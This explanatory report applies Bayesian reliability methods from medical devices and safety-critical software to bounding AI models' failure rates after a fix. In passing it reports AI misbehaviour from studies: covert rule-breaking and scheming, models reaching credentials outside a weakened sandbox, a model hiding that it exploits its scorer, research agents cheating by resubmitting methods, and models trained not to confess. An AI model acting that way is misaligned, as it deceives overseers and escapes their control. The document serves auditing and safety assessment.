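Most makers of safety-critical software don't have even 50 earlier products. An AI developer could more easily retrain that many models, but the models would have to come from the same population as the new one. Zhao and colleagues would find a claim that products share a population most convincing if the same team had built them all with the same methods, under similar budgets and deadlines. They also warned that an assessor might accidentally choose earlier products that were more reliable than the rest.

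### Borrow the effect of the fix

As in drug trials, a comparison transfers better than a single rate, so the developer should borrow how much the fix changed the failure rate, not the failure rate afterwards. A change of −3 in the log-odds of failure divides the odds by about 20, whatever they were before. A change in percentage points is harder to transfer, since a fix that cut one model's failure rate from 13% to 1% cannot cut another's by 12 points if it starts at 5%.

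Suppose the fix lowers the log-odds of failure by 3 on average, and the standard deviation between models is 1. If an analyst has estimated both figures from k models, the 95% prediction interval for the next model is

−3 ± t × 1 × √(1 + 1/k),

where t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. It is large when k is small because a few models give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. The next table also shows what the interval would mean for a new model that fails in 5% of cases before the fix.

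| Earlier models | 95% prediction for the change in log-odds | Failure rate after the fix, if 5% before |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −6.6 to +0.6 | 0.007% to 8.4% |
| 20 | −5.1 to −0.9 | 0.03% to 2.2% |
| Unlimited | −5.0 to −1.0 | 0.04% to 1.8% |

With data from four models, the analyst cannot rule out that the fix will do nothing for a fifth, or make it slightly worse, even though the average effect is large and the fix may have worked on all four. Twenty models are enough to predict some benefit for the next one. Adding more hardly narrows the prediction interval, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from real differences between models.

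The prediction is useful only if the developer also knows how often the new model failed before the fix. That rate is usually easy to measure. A model that fails in 5% of cases should produce about 15 failures in 300 tests, enough to place its failure rate between roughly 3% and 8%. The developer only has to keep a copy of the model from before the fix and run the same scenarios on it.

A high starting rate makes the claim of 0.1% hard to reach. From 5%, an average fix leaves a failure rate of 0.26%. With evidence from twenty models, the claim has an 18% probability before the audit and about 34% after 300 clean tests. If the unfixed model failed in only 0.5% of cases, the claim would have a 90% probability before the audit and about 94% afterwards. (These figures treat the starting rate as known. A rate of 0.5% would take several thousand tests to measure well, so the developer would lose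 much of the saving.)

### How well have fixes worked on AI models?

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research tested a fix for covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information from users. They trained two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of anti-scheming principles before acting. They then tested the models in more than 180 environments, most of them unlike those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

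In log-odds, these are changes of −3.6 and −3.5. Both effects are large, and the rates after training are so low that rounding alone could account for the difference between them. If an analyst takes the two results at face value, the prediction formula gives an interval of −5.3 to −1.8 for a third model. But two models can agree by luck, and these two came from the same company and the same generation. The results are good evidence that the training would help a closely related model, but they do not support a claim of 0.1% for that model, since neither of the original two got that low.

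In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to look for training methods that would reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents worked on open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

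For every failure, the leading method also improved the small model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then repeated the training on a larger model, 1.8 to 4.7 times the size, and the selected methods kept their gains, so all ten fixes transferred. By Littlewood and Strigini's counting formula, another fix chosen the same way would have about a 92% chance of also helping a somewhat larger model.

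Showing that a fix helps is a much weaker result than showing that it makes a failure rare. In two runs on sycophancy, the best methods closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. Each fix also has results from only two models, too few to estimate how much its effect varies. Together, the ten fixes are better evidence about how the agents find fixes than about any particular fix.

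The measured gains are probably too large as well. The agents produced roughly 150 scored methods for each failure, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best of so many noisy scores biases the result upwards. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Some agents tried to exploit this noise, and 26 of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

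Scores on new tests are less biased because the agents could not optimise for them. Chen and colleagues also ran open-ended conversations designed to provoke the failures, and did not use the results to choose a method. Models trained with the selected methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure.

A fix that an agent has tuned to one benchmark may not work on others. In one trial, agents optimised a defence against prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model is reading) on a single benchmark, where their best method closed 71% of the gap. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second benchmark for the same failure and widened the gap by 12% on a third. An auditor who hears that a fix "worked" on ten models should therefore ask whether the developer measured it on the tests that guided its design.

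The choice of models creates another bias. For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose the model with the most room to improve, which suited their purpose. A developer's newest model may already have had extensive safety training, so it may have less room to improve. After the fixes, scores for following instructions also fell in all ten cases, although the researchers could not distinguish the individual drops from chance.

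### Does a fix still work on a much larger model?

The larger models in these tests had at most about 33 billion parameters. Leading developers rarely publish the size of their best models, but those models are far more capable, so the tests cover only the low end of the capability range that matters.

Chen and colleagues did work with more capable models, but in each case the agents developed the fix on the model they were trying to improve. They ran new searches on two open models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters and reduced all ten failures together. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. These experiments suggest that developers can find fixes for stronger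 models, but they do not test whether a fix from a weaker model carries over unchanged.

A developer could test this directly by choosing a fix using only its older models, writing down the predicted effect on the next one, and then applying the fix unchanged. After doing this for several generations, the developer would know how accurate such predictions are. It would also have to repeat the measurements at the end of training, since Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

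Some fixes may make a different model worse. Consistency training, for instance, teaches a model to give the same answer however a user frames the question. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper which found that this training can reinforce misaligned tendencies the model already has. It could therefore help a mostly honest model and harm a less honest one, so the positive end of the four-model prediction is a realistic possibility.

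### When the next model is more capable

The prediction intervals assume that the new model is exchangeable with the old ones, which is hard to accept after a jump in capability. A stronger model may understand the purpose of the training better and apply it more widely. It may also fail in ways the training never covered, or notice more often that it is being tested.

Rates of a behavior can change greatly between successive Claude models. Anthropic placed several of them in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. If an analyst treated all three models as exchangeable, the 95% prediction interval for a fourth would run from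 0.002% to 99.8%, though the last two figures alone could suggest that the rate hardly varies between models.

That interval is very wide, partly because it is based on only three models and partly because those models are probably not exchangeable. Anthropic presumably tried to reduce this behaviour after Mythos 5, and a fourth model would benefit from the same work. But we can't tell from the three rates which change in training caused the drop, or whether it would have the same effect on a stronger model. Testing before and after each change would be more useful than comparing the rates across releases.

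A developer can allow for a jump in capability by adding a layer for model generations. Suppose the effect of a fix varies between generations with a standard deviation of 1, on top of the same variation between models within a generation. All twenty earlier models belong to one generation and the new model belongs to the next. The 95% prediction interval then runs from about −6.4 to +0.4, almost as wide as the interval from four models without this layer. The developer cannot estimate the new standard deviation from a single generation, so they have to choose it by judgement. Setting it to zero is also a judgement, and probably a worse one than assuming some variation between generations.

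With results from several generations of models, an analyst could instead estimate how the effect changes with capability, as the researchers planning the multiple sclerosis trial did with age. The new model would still be more capable than any in the data, and a trend among weaker models may stop or reverse. The analyst should therefore widen the range of predicted effects as the gap in capability grows.

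### Fixes that nobody reports

Companies and researchers have little reason to publish a fix that failed. Leaving out failures makes the effect look too large on average and too consistent across models. The false consistency is worse for a hierarchical model, because apparent consistency determines how much the analyst borrows from the other models.

Suppose a fix lowers the log-odds of failure by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between models. Developers try it on 40 models and report only the 20 on which it worked better than average. An analyst who applied the correct procedure to those 20 results would estimate an average effect of about −2.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and would predict an effect between −4.1 and −1.5 on the next model. But the fix would lower the log-odds by less than 1.5 on 31% of models, so the analyst would have borrowed far too much from the reported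 results.

More published successes do not solve this problem, because the missing results are the ones that would widen the interval. An auditor can ask the developer for a complete list of its own attempts, but usually has no such list for other companies' fixes. A cautious auditor could use the published results to decide which fixes to test, and estimate the effect only from models whose full record is available.

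## Can an argument about mechanism tighten the bound?

A fix's good record on other models suggests that it works but doesn't explain why. The developer may also have an explanation, for example that the failure had a single cause and the fix removed it. A Bayesian analysis can use such an argument about mechanism to justify giving more weight to other data, such as the 3,000 old tests, or as the basis for a separate prior.

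### Mechanism as a reason to borrow

The company that tested empagliflozin and linagliptin in children used an argument about mechanism to justify borrowing. It predicted the children's responses with pharmacometric models, which are equations that relate a patient's response to the drug's dose and the patient's characteristics.

In its 2026 draft, FDA calls this assuming a "functional dependence", meaning that analysts can calculate the expected result in a new group from earlier results. A simpler case is a trial that enrols two kinds of patient whom earlier trials studied separately. If the drug had an effect of 1.0 in one group and 0.5 in the other, and the new trial takes 60% of its patients from the first group, the prior should centre on 0.8. FDA also allows for a bias parameter that shifts the old results up or down, which might suit a company with reliable evidence of how far off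 they are.

An AI developer could try something similar. Suppose researchers find that a model conceals mistakes only when a certain internal signal is strong, and that in the old models the failure rate fell steadily as the fix weakened this signal. They could then measure the signal in the new model and predict its failure rate. The predicted rate might be higher than the old models' rate if the fix weakened the signal only half as much in the new model.

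A model of the mechanism can correct only for differences that its builders know about, so FDA still expects companies to discount the earlier evidence.

### Turning an engineering model into prior data

Device engineers have gone further and used a model of the mechanism as the prior. Haddad, Himes and colleagues (2017), in *Incorporation of stochastic engineering models as prior information*, worked out how to do this for defibrillator leads, the wires that carry shocks from an implanted defibrillator to the heart. A lead bends as the heart beats and the shoulder moves, and may fracture after years of bending. Few leads fracture during a trial, so the trial alone provides little evidence about long-term reliability.

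*In silico assessment of biomedical products* (Viceconti, Cobelli and colleagues, 2017) sets out the steps. Engineers measure how leads bend inside patients and how much bending they withstand on a test bench. A computer then creates a "virtual patient" by randomly picking a bending pattern, an activity level and a lead strength from the measured ranges, and calculates when that lead would break. Repeating this many times gives a fracture rate for a group. The computer simulates many such groups, each with slightly different assumptions about the ranges, so that the prior reflects uncertainty in the measurements.

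Simulated patients cost almost nothing. One study of a pacemaker described by Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues (2024), in *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*, used 50 million of them. At full weight they would overwhelm any trial, so Haddad and colleagues adapted the power prior. The company and the regulator agree beforehand on the largest number of virtual patients that may count. A discount function then reduces this number if the simulation and the trial disagree:

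virtual patients counted = maximum × [1 − e^(−(A/λ)^k)].

A is an agreement score from 0 to 1, and λ and k control how quickly the discount takes effect. For example, with a maximum of 500, λ = 0.25 and k = 3, all 500 count if agreement is perfect, 316 count at a score of 0.25, and 31 count at a score of 0.1.

Pathmanathan and colleagues note that the score is deliberately asymmetric. Predicting more fractures than the trial finds is better than predicting fewer, because overprediction makes the lead look worse than it is.

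Haddad and colleagues tried several discount functions and found that the choice affected both the false approval rate and the power, even with the same number of real patients. They concluded that virtual patients can shorten a trial while keeping false approvals under control. But if the simulations are complete before the trial starts, Kopp-Schneider's theorem still applies, so "under control" has to mean held to an agreed rate, which may be higher than the rate without borrowing.

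### How well did the simulation predict?

The medical device company Medtronic used this method in a trial of a new, thinner lead. Two earlier thin leads had been recalled, including Medtronic's own Sprint Fidelis in 2007 after many fractures, so there was reason for caution. *Rationale and design of the Lead Evaluation for Defibrillation and Reliability study* (Crossley, Sanders and colleagues, 2023) reports that the engineers checked their simulation against field records of both the Fidelis and a successful lead, the Quattro. This made the simulation much more convincing than one that had only ever predicted success.

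The company planned to enrol at least 500 real patients and to use at most 500 virtual ones. The virtual patients counted only towards a secondary objective, which was to estimate how many leads would stay free of fractures. The plan also required a second estimate without them. For the main safety objective, the company used a sceptical prior and no virtual patients.

The trial was also large enough to detect a very bad lead. The planners calculated that a good lead had a 94% chance of producing no more than one fracture by six months after the 500th implant, while a lead as poor as the Fidelis had a 1.4% chance. That result would therefore be 67 times as likely with the good lead. But the poor lead fractured 16 times as often as the good one in its first year, and the trial could not have reliably detected a lead that was only twice as bad as predicted.

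*Safety and Efficacy of the Novel OmniaSecure Defibrillation Lead Through Long-Term Follow-Up* (Crossley, Sanders and colleagues, December 2025) reported the final results. There was one fracture among 643 patients, 2.3 years after implantation. An estimated 99.8% of leads had no fracture at three years, and the simulation had predicted 99.9%.

This result supports the simulation but is not a severe test of it. One fracture in 643 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.7%, seven times the predicted rate. The simulation also predicts that 98.2% of leads will have no fracture after ten years, so most of the fractures it predicts would come after the trial had ended. Only 154 patients had completed a three-year visit. A longer study of the lead is under way.

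Other simulations have contributed less. In *Bayesian Augmented Clinical Trials in TB Therapeutic Vaccination*, Kiagias, Russo and colleagues (2021) applied the same kind of discount to a simulator of tuberculosis patients. They used artificial data in place of a real trial with 75 patients per group. The method added about 25 virtual patients to each group, but the estimates became no more precise.

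### When is a simulation credible?

FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) gives device makers a framework for showing that a simulation is credible, meaning that its predictions can be trusted for a particular use. A simulation may be credible for comparing two lead designs but not for predicting how many leads will break in ten years. The framework is risk-based, so a company needs more evidence when the decision depends heavily on the simulation or when a wrong decision could do serious harm.

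Engineers check that the software solves its equations correctly, compare its predictions with real data, and estimate how uncertain the predictions are. Pathmanathan and colleagues, several of whom work at FDA, discuss how to do this when a simulation has many parts. A lead simulation needs a model of the device and a model of the patient, and sometimes a third that converts a physical quantity such as strain into a medical outcome. Engineers can test each part separately, but the combined result may be no more reliable than the least reliable part. A better test compares the predictions for the whole simulated group with results from real patients. Those results must not have been used to build the model, because a model will fit the data it was built from.

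FDA has sometimes accepted simulation for a more limited purpose. In January 2008 it accepted a simulator with 300 virtual diabetes patients as a substitute for animal tests of artificial pancreases, which measure blood sugar and deliver insulin automatically. Three months later it allowed a human trial based on safety evidence that came entirely from this simulator. Viceconti and colleagues stress that good performance in the simulator does not guarantee good performance in people. The simulator helped rule out bad designs and justified moving to the next stage of testing, but the final claim still needed a trial.

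Such evidence is hard to review. Between 2015 and 2017, a group of companies and FDA staff submitted an application for an imaginary lead to see how reviewers would handle virtual patients. Myers (2019) reported in *Mock Submissions to FDA/CDRH* that clinicians, statisticians and engineers had to work together on the review, and that reviewers needed extensive contact with the applicants to find where they had misunderstood one another.

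The 2023 guidance covers models based on physics or another known mechanism. It does not apply to standalone machine-learning models, as MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* points out. Engineers understood metal fatigue long before they simulated this lead. AI researchers have no comparable theory of why a language model conceals a mistake, so they would have to show both that their account of the mechanism is right and that they have applied it correctly.

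### Claiming that a program is perfect

Software engineers sometimes use arguments about mechanism to claim that a program is perfect, meaning that it has no relevant faults. This is more ambitious than claiming that it rarely fails. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, so they state a probability of perfection.

*Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) explains why it is attractive to argue that a system is perfect. Suppose an operator wants to be 99% confident that a safety system will work every time it has to act. If it will act 100 times in its life, its probability of failure each time must be no more than about one in 10,000. If it will act 10,000 times, the limit falls to about one in a million. But an operator who is 99% confident that the system is perfect can be 99% confident that it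 will work every time, however often it has to act.

For a model that people use a million times, the failure probability per use would have to be about one in 100 million. Showing that with 95% confidence would take 300 million tests without a failure. A claim of perfection doesn't require that many tests because it relies on a different kind of evidence, such as a design simple enough for its makers to get right.

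Testing does little to establish that a program is perfect, because a program that fails once in a billion uses will also pass any practical test. When Zhao and colleagues calculated the lowest probability of perfection consistent with an assessor's limited beliefs, they found it too conservative to be useful. They had to ask the assessor to rule out some unreasonable priors before seeing the test results.

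A simple program can also protect a complicated one. Zhao and colleagues describe a result by Littlewood and Rushby for a system with two parts, either of which can prevent an accident. Part A is complicated and fails with a known probability. Part B is simple and may be perfect. The chance that both fail on a random occasion is then at most

(failure probability of A) × (probability that B is imperfect).

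The formula assumes the worst case, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Engineers cannot multiply the failure rates of two ordinary programs to find how often both fail together, because both may fail on the same difficult cases.

Suppose an AI model fails in 0.99% of cases, the upper bound from the audit, and a small program that blocks its dangerous commands has a 10% chance of being imperfect. The chance that the next case causes harm is then at most 0.099%. This doesn't establish the developer's claim that the rate of harm is below 0.1%, because if the blocker is imperfect, harm could occur in nearly 1% of cases for as long as people use the system. Without other evidence about the model, the developer can be only 90% confident in the claim. To reach 95% from the blocker alone, the developer must be 95% sure that it is perfect.

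### Could a neural network be perfect?

Probability of perfection suits small programs because people can analyse them completely. Engineers can specify exactly what the program should do, examine every path through the code, and sometimes prove mathematically that it meets its specification. The remaining doubt is mostly about whether the specification or the analysis contains a mistake.

The same argument for a neural network would require an exact definition of failure and an analysis that covered every input in the intended use. The analysis would also have to apply to the network as it runs, including how it rounds numbers, and someone would have to repeat it after each round of training. This may be realistic for a small network that controls one valve. For a large language model, even the definition is a problem, because nobody has an exact mathematical test for whether an answer conceals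 a mistake.

Language models usually choose each word at random from a list of probabilities, and almost every word has at least a tiny chance, so a harmful answer may be extremely unlikely but still possible. The developer could still argue that the failure probability is practically zero, but claims about such small probabilities are hard to support. Perfection is a more plausible goal for a simple blocker around the model, provided the failure is one a simple program can recognise, such as an attempt to open a network connection.

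### What would an argument about an AI model claim?

AI developers have two kinds of evidence about mechanism. One is interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. Researchers might find that a pattern of internal activity accompanied concealed mistakes in the old model and no longer appears in the new one. This finding supports the developer's claim only if the pattern is a cause of the failure and the new model has no other way of producing the same behaviour. Researchers can test the first condition by switching the pattern on and off and observing how the model's answers change. The second condition is much harder to establish.

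A training-based argument starts from how the developer made the model. For example, the developer might argue that the model could have learned to conceal mistakes only if training rewarded concealment, and that the training records show no such reward. This argument holds only if the records are complete and the model learned nothing that its training did not directly reward.

Either argument can sound convincing and be wrong. A reviewer cannot easily judge it by reading it, but blind tests can show how often the people who make such arguments are right. One team trains a hidden fault into some of a set of models. Another team, without knowing which models are faulty, examines them all and gives a verdict on each. The detection rate is the share of faulty models the second team catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound models it wrongly calls faulty.

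### Detection rates so far

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an early exercise of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the fault was. Three found the fault, using a mixture of interpretability, searches of the training data and conversations with the model. The team that failed could talk to the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data.

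Three out of four is encouraging but imprecise. Even if the four attempts were a fair sample, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. All four teams studied the same model, so the exercise measured how often people find one particular fault. It could not measure false alarms because no team examined a sound model.

The exercise also weakens a simple training-based argument. The model exploited some flaws that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting, apparently because it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from the scoring system. An analyst who looked only for direct rewards would have missed this behavior.

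Automated investigators did worse on the same model. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent found the root cause in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many separate investigations raised this to 42%. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Some interpretability tools helped, but the investigating agent did best with tools that only queried the model from outside. Tools that worked well by themselves did not always help the agent that used them, so a reviewer should ask for the detection rate of the whole procedure, including the person or agent that draws the conclusion.

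### From a track record to a likelihood ratio

Once a method has a track record, Bayes' theorem shows how much its result should change the odds of a fault. Suppose a method flags 80% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones. A faulty model then has a 20% chance of a clear result, and a sound model has a 90% chance. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 20%, or 4.5, so a clear result divides the odds of a fault by 4.5.

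A reviewer who starts with a 20% doubt about the new model should end with

0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 5.3%.

If the method finds only 40% of faults, a clear result is only 1.5 times as likely from a sound model as from a faulty one, and the doubt falls to 14%. The false alarm rate matters less here. If it were 30% instead of 10%, the better method would still reduce the doubt to about 7%.

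To see how this affects the upper bound, suppose "sound" means a failure probability of at most 0.01%. The reviewer starts out 80% sure that the new model is sound. If it isn't, the reviewer assumes the worst case, a failure probability just above 0.1%. The false alarm rate in the table stays at 10%.

| Faults the method finds | Doubt after a clear result | Confidence in 0.1% after 300 clean tests | Clean tests needed for 95% |
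|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 20% | 84% | about 1,730 |
| 13% | 19% | 84% | about 1,690 |
| 40% | 14% | 89% | about 1,280 |
| 80% | 5.3% | 96% | about 60 |

With the best method in the table, the existing audit is enough to support the claim. A clear result from that method is worth about 1,670 clean tests, compared with about 450 for the method that finds 40% of faults. These figures do not depend on the reviewer's starting doubt. Each is the natural logarithm of the result's likelihood ratio divided by 0.0009, the amount each clean test adds to the log-odds that the model is sound.

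An argument about mechanism can tighten the bound a great deal, but the audit then contributes very little. In the last row, the reviewer is 94.7% sure of the claim before the audit begins. Under FDA's check on whether a prior nearly proves the claim, this prior would face the same objection as that of the developer who counted 2,900 old tests. The reviewer is relying mainly on the 80% detection rate and needs good evidence for it.

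A detection rate is much easier to measure than a failure probability of 0.1%. If a method finds all the faults in 14 faulty models, we can be 95% confident that its detection rate is above 80%. Showing that its false alarm rate is below 10% takes 29 sound models without a false alarm. If a method found 16 faults out of 20, its observed detection rate is 80%, but a cautious reviewer would use the lower bound of about 60%. At that rate, a clear result still leaves a doubt of 10%.

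### Planted faults and natural ones

The calculation assumes that the method finds natural faults as often as planted ones. A planted fault usually has a single cause, which the organisers chose and trained into the model over a short period. A natural fault may emerge gradually from many parts of training and have no single cause to find. If a method catches 80% of planted faults but only 40% of natural ones, a reviewer who relied on the blind tests would report 5% doubt when 14% was justified.

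Planted faults could also be harder to find than real ones, because organisers can deliberately hide them. In *AuditBench*, investigators had more success with models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions than with those that had learned it from examples. They had less success when extra training had taught the model not to confess. A detection rate therefore applies only to the method used to plant the faults. Reviewers should ask for results from several methods and give most weight to the lowest rate, unless there is reason to think it is unrepresentative.

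Rare failures may be harder to detect too. Organisers have to know that their planted fault works, so they tend to choose behaviour that appears often, but the AI developer is worried about a fault that appears in perhaps one case in 500. A method that works by provoking the behaviour would probably miss the rare fault more often, though the fault's traces inside the model could be just as clear.

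Developers can reduce this problem by testing the method on natural faults they already know about. The Fidelis served this purpose for the lead simulation. In the running example, the developer could keep copies of the older models from before and after the fix, remove the labels, and ask investigators which copies still had the failure. The investigators should not have used those models to develop their method or seen the results of the 3,000 tests.

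Training can make a detection method stop working. If the developer uses an internal signal to decide when the fix is complete, training may hide the signal and leave the behaviour in place. The method would then probably find nothing whether or not the fix had worked. The developer must either take the detection rate from models that went through the same kind of training, or keep one method out of training and use it only for the final inspection.

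### Counting the same evidence twice

An argument about mechanism often draws on evidence that appears elsewhere in the safety case. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that the 3,000 old tests apply to the new model, with Beta(1, 99) as the cautious alternative, but needs to be 93% sure to support the claim. The developer then finds that the fix acts on the same internal pattern in both models. The method used detects 80% of real differences and wrongly reports a difference in 10% of cases where there is none. The reviewer's confidence that the tests apply rises to about 95%, and a clean audit can now establish the claim. The reviewer can legitimately use the finding this way, but cannot then count it again as separate evidence that the new model is sound.

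The reviewer's starting doubt can contain the same mistake. An expert who has heard about the clear inspection may already have taken it into account when giving a figure of 20%. Applying the likelihood ratio would then reduce the doubt to 5% without any new information. Experts should therefore record their doubts before they learn the inspection result.

Two inspections may also make the same errors. If two methods each find 80% of faults and their errors are independent, two clear results reduce a 20% doubt to 1.2%. If they always give the same verdict, the second result adds nothing, and the doubt stays at the 5.3% left after the first. Blind tests can measure this overlap if both methods examine the same models. Suppose the first method misses ten of 50 faults and the second finds only two of those ten. The second then detects only 20% of the faults the first missed. With false alarms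 still at 10%, a clear result from the second would lower the doubt only from 5.3% to 4.7%.

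## What if the audit does not represent real use?

Every calculation so far has used (1 − p)^n as the chance that a model passes n tests. Bayes' theorem uses this formula to update the prior, so if the formula is wrong, the posterior will be wrong too, however good the prior was. The formula holds only if the tests are independent, the auditor draws them at random from the model's real use, and the model behaves in them as it would with a real user. AI audits can easily violate all of these conditions, usually in ways that make the model look safer than it is.

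### Three hundred tests from thirty templates

Suppose the auditor wrote 30 templates and made ten versions of each by changing names, files and wording. A model that handles one version safely will probably handle the other nine safely too, so those nine add little. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If each template has k tests and the results of two tests from the same template have correlation r, they divide the number of tests by

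1 + (k − 1)r.

With ten tests per template and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5. This gives about 55 independent tests and an upper bound of about 5%, the same figures as for ten runs of each scenario earlier.

This is an approximation, because the correction was designed for averages, not for runs without a failure. It works well if each template either never causes a failure or causes one about half the time, in which case the bound is 5.0%. If the templates' failure rates follow a beta distribution with the same correlation, the bound is only 3.4%.

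Running more versions of the same templates helps little. At a correlation of 0.5, thirty templates give no more information than 60 independent tests, even if the auditor runs each one a thousand times. To support the claim of 0.1% with ten versions per template, the auditor would need about 1,650 templates.

The 3,000 earlier tests may have the same problem. If the developer ran them on the same 30 templates, and the correlation of 0.5 also holds between models, all 3,300 results carry about as much information as 59 independent tests. Borrowing then lowers the bound only from 5.3% to 4.9%.

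A clean audit gives no information about how correlated the tests are, because there are no failures to show whether they cluster. The auditor could estimate the correlation by running the same templates on the model from before the fix. If that model fails 15 times and all 15 failures come from two templates, tests from the same template are strongly correlated. The fix might change this pattern, but the earlier model's results are a better guide than assuming the tests are independent.

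### When more clean tests lower confidence

Auditors are rarely certain whether their tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference so that assessors can state their doubt about independence and see how much it matters.

They use a model of test results with two unknowns. One is the failure probability p, and the other is λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of n clean tests is

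(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]^(n−1).

If λ equals p, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the one before, so the chance of a clean run is 1 − p regardless of its length. A system that fails in 0.1% of cases would then have a 99.9% chance of passing every test.

Salako and Zhao tried this on a nuclear protection system that had to fail less than once in 10,000 demands. They considered three assessors who, before testing, were 60%, 63% and 83% confident that the system met this requirement. Each also gave a 5% probability to positive correlation, meaning that results tend to repeat. At first, the assessors' worst-case confidence was close to what the ordinary calculation gives. As clean tests accumulated, it rose more slowly, reached a peak and then fell towards zero. Salako and Zhao proved that, with a continuous prior,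 this eventually happens whenever the assessor gives positive correlation a probability above zero.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* obtains the same pattern for assessors who state only partial beliefs about the failure probability. In the running example, suppose the assessor believes with probability t that p is at most e, and with probability d that the results are positively correlated. For a claim that p is at most b, the worst-case confidence is

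t(1 − e)^n / [t(1 − e)^n + d(1 − b) + (1 − t − d)(1 − b)^n].

The term d(1 − b) does not shrink as n grows, because it represents a model just over the limit whose failures the tests cannot reveal. The table assumes a 90% belief that the failure probability is at most 0.01%, and gives the worst-case confidence that it is below 0.1%.

| Clean tests | No doubt about independence | 1% doubt | 5% doubt |
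|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 92% | 92% | 91% |
| 2,200 | 98% | 97% | 93% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 97% | 87% |
| 50,000 | Almost 100% | 38% | 11% |

With a 1% doubt about independence, the developer needs about 1,010 clean tests to reach 95%, compared with 830 if independence is certain. With a 5% doubt, no number of clean tests is enough. Small doubts matter even more when the claim is strict. In one example with 100,000 clean tests, the 99% upper bound was 0.0047% under independence, but assigning a 0.35% probability to positive correlation raised it to 10%.

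The steep fall in the last row is partly a product of the method. The worst prior puts the whole 90% belief at exactly 0.01%, and a model with that failure rate would rarely pass 50,000 tests. An assessor who thinks the model might never fail avoids the fall, but confidence still has a ceiling of

t / [t + (1 − b)d].

With a 90% belief that the model never fails and a 5% doubt about independence, confidence cannot exceed 94.7%, which is just below what the developer needs.

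Salako and Zhao give practical reasons why an unreliable system might keep passing its tests. The test cases may be unusually easy, the procedure that generates them may never produce the inputs that cause failures, or the check on the results may miss failures. Running more of the same tests cannot rule out any of these, so the assessor needs other evidence.

A few isolated failures can be reassuring. They show that the tests can detect a failure, and if a long clean run follows, perfect correlation between test results cannot explain it. An AI auditor can get some of this reassurance without waiting for the new model to fail. If the unfixed model fails in the same scenarios, the auditor knows that those scenarios can provoke the failure. The auditor can also slip transcripts with known failures into the set the graders read. If the graders catch all 30, the auditor can be 95% confident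 that they catch at least 90% of such failures.

### Tests chosen to find failures

Auditors often look for failures deliberately. In red-teaming, people or AI systems search for inputs that make a model misbehave. This is a good way to find faults, but the results do not directly give a failure probability. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* requires an auditor to generate each test case with the probability it has in real use. Engineers call this distribution the operational profile.

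If a red team finds failures in 5% of its attempts, the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. If it finds no failures in 300 attempts, that may be stronger evidence than 300 random tests without a failure, but nobody can tell how much stronger without knowing how its attempts compare with ordinary use.

An auditor can sometimes correct for deliberate selection of tests. Suppose 10% of real use is high-risk, for example because the model has access to passwords, and the auditor runs 200 of the 300 tests there. If no test fails, the upper bound on the failure rate for all use is about 2.7%, higher than the 0.99% from random sampling, because only 100 tests cover the other 90% of use and could miss a fairly high failure rate there.

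If the auditor has good reason to believe that the model fails only in high-risk use, all 300 tests should be of high-risk use. A clean audit then gives an upper bound of 0.99% for high-risk use and 0.099% for all use, which supports the developer's claim without any borrowed tests. This may be the most efficient use of prior evidence available to the developer, but the belief about ordinary use has to be right. If the model fails in just 0.05% of ordinary cases, the bound for all use should be 0.14%, and the audit could not have revealed the mistake because it didn't test ordinary use.

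### Tests the fix has already seen

Developers usually design a fix by studying cases in which the model failed. If the audit includes those cases, the model may pass them because it learned the right responses in training, even if it still fails on similar cases. A case the model was certain to pass does not tighten the bound. If 240 of the 300 scenarios were such cases, only 60 would count, and the bound would be 4.9%.

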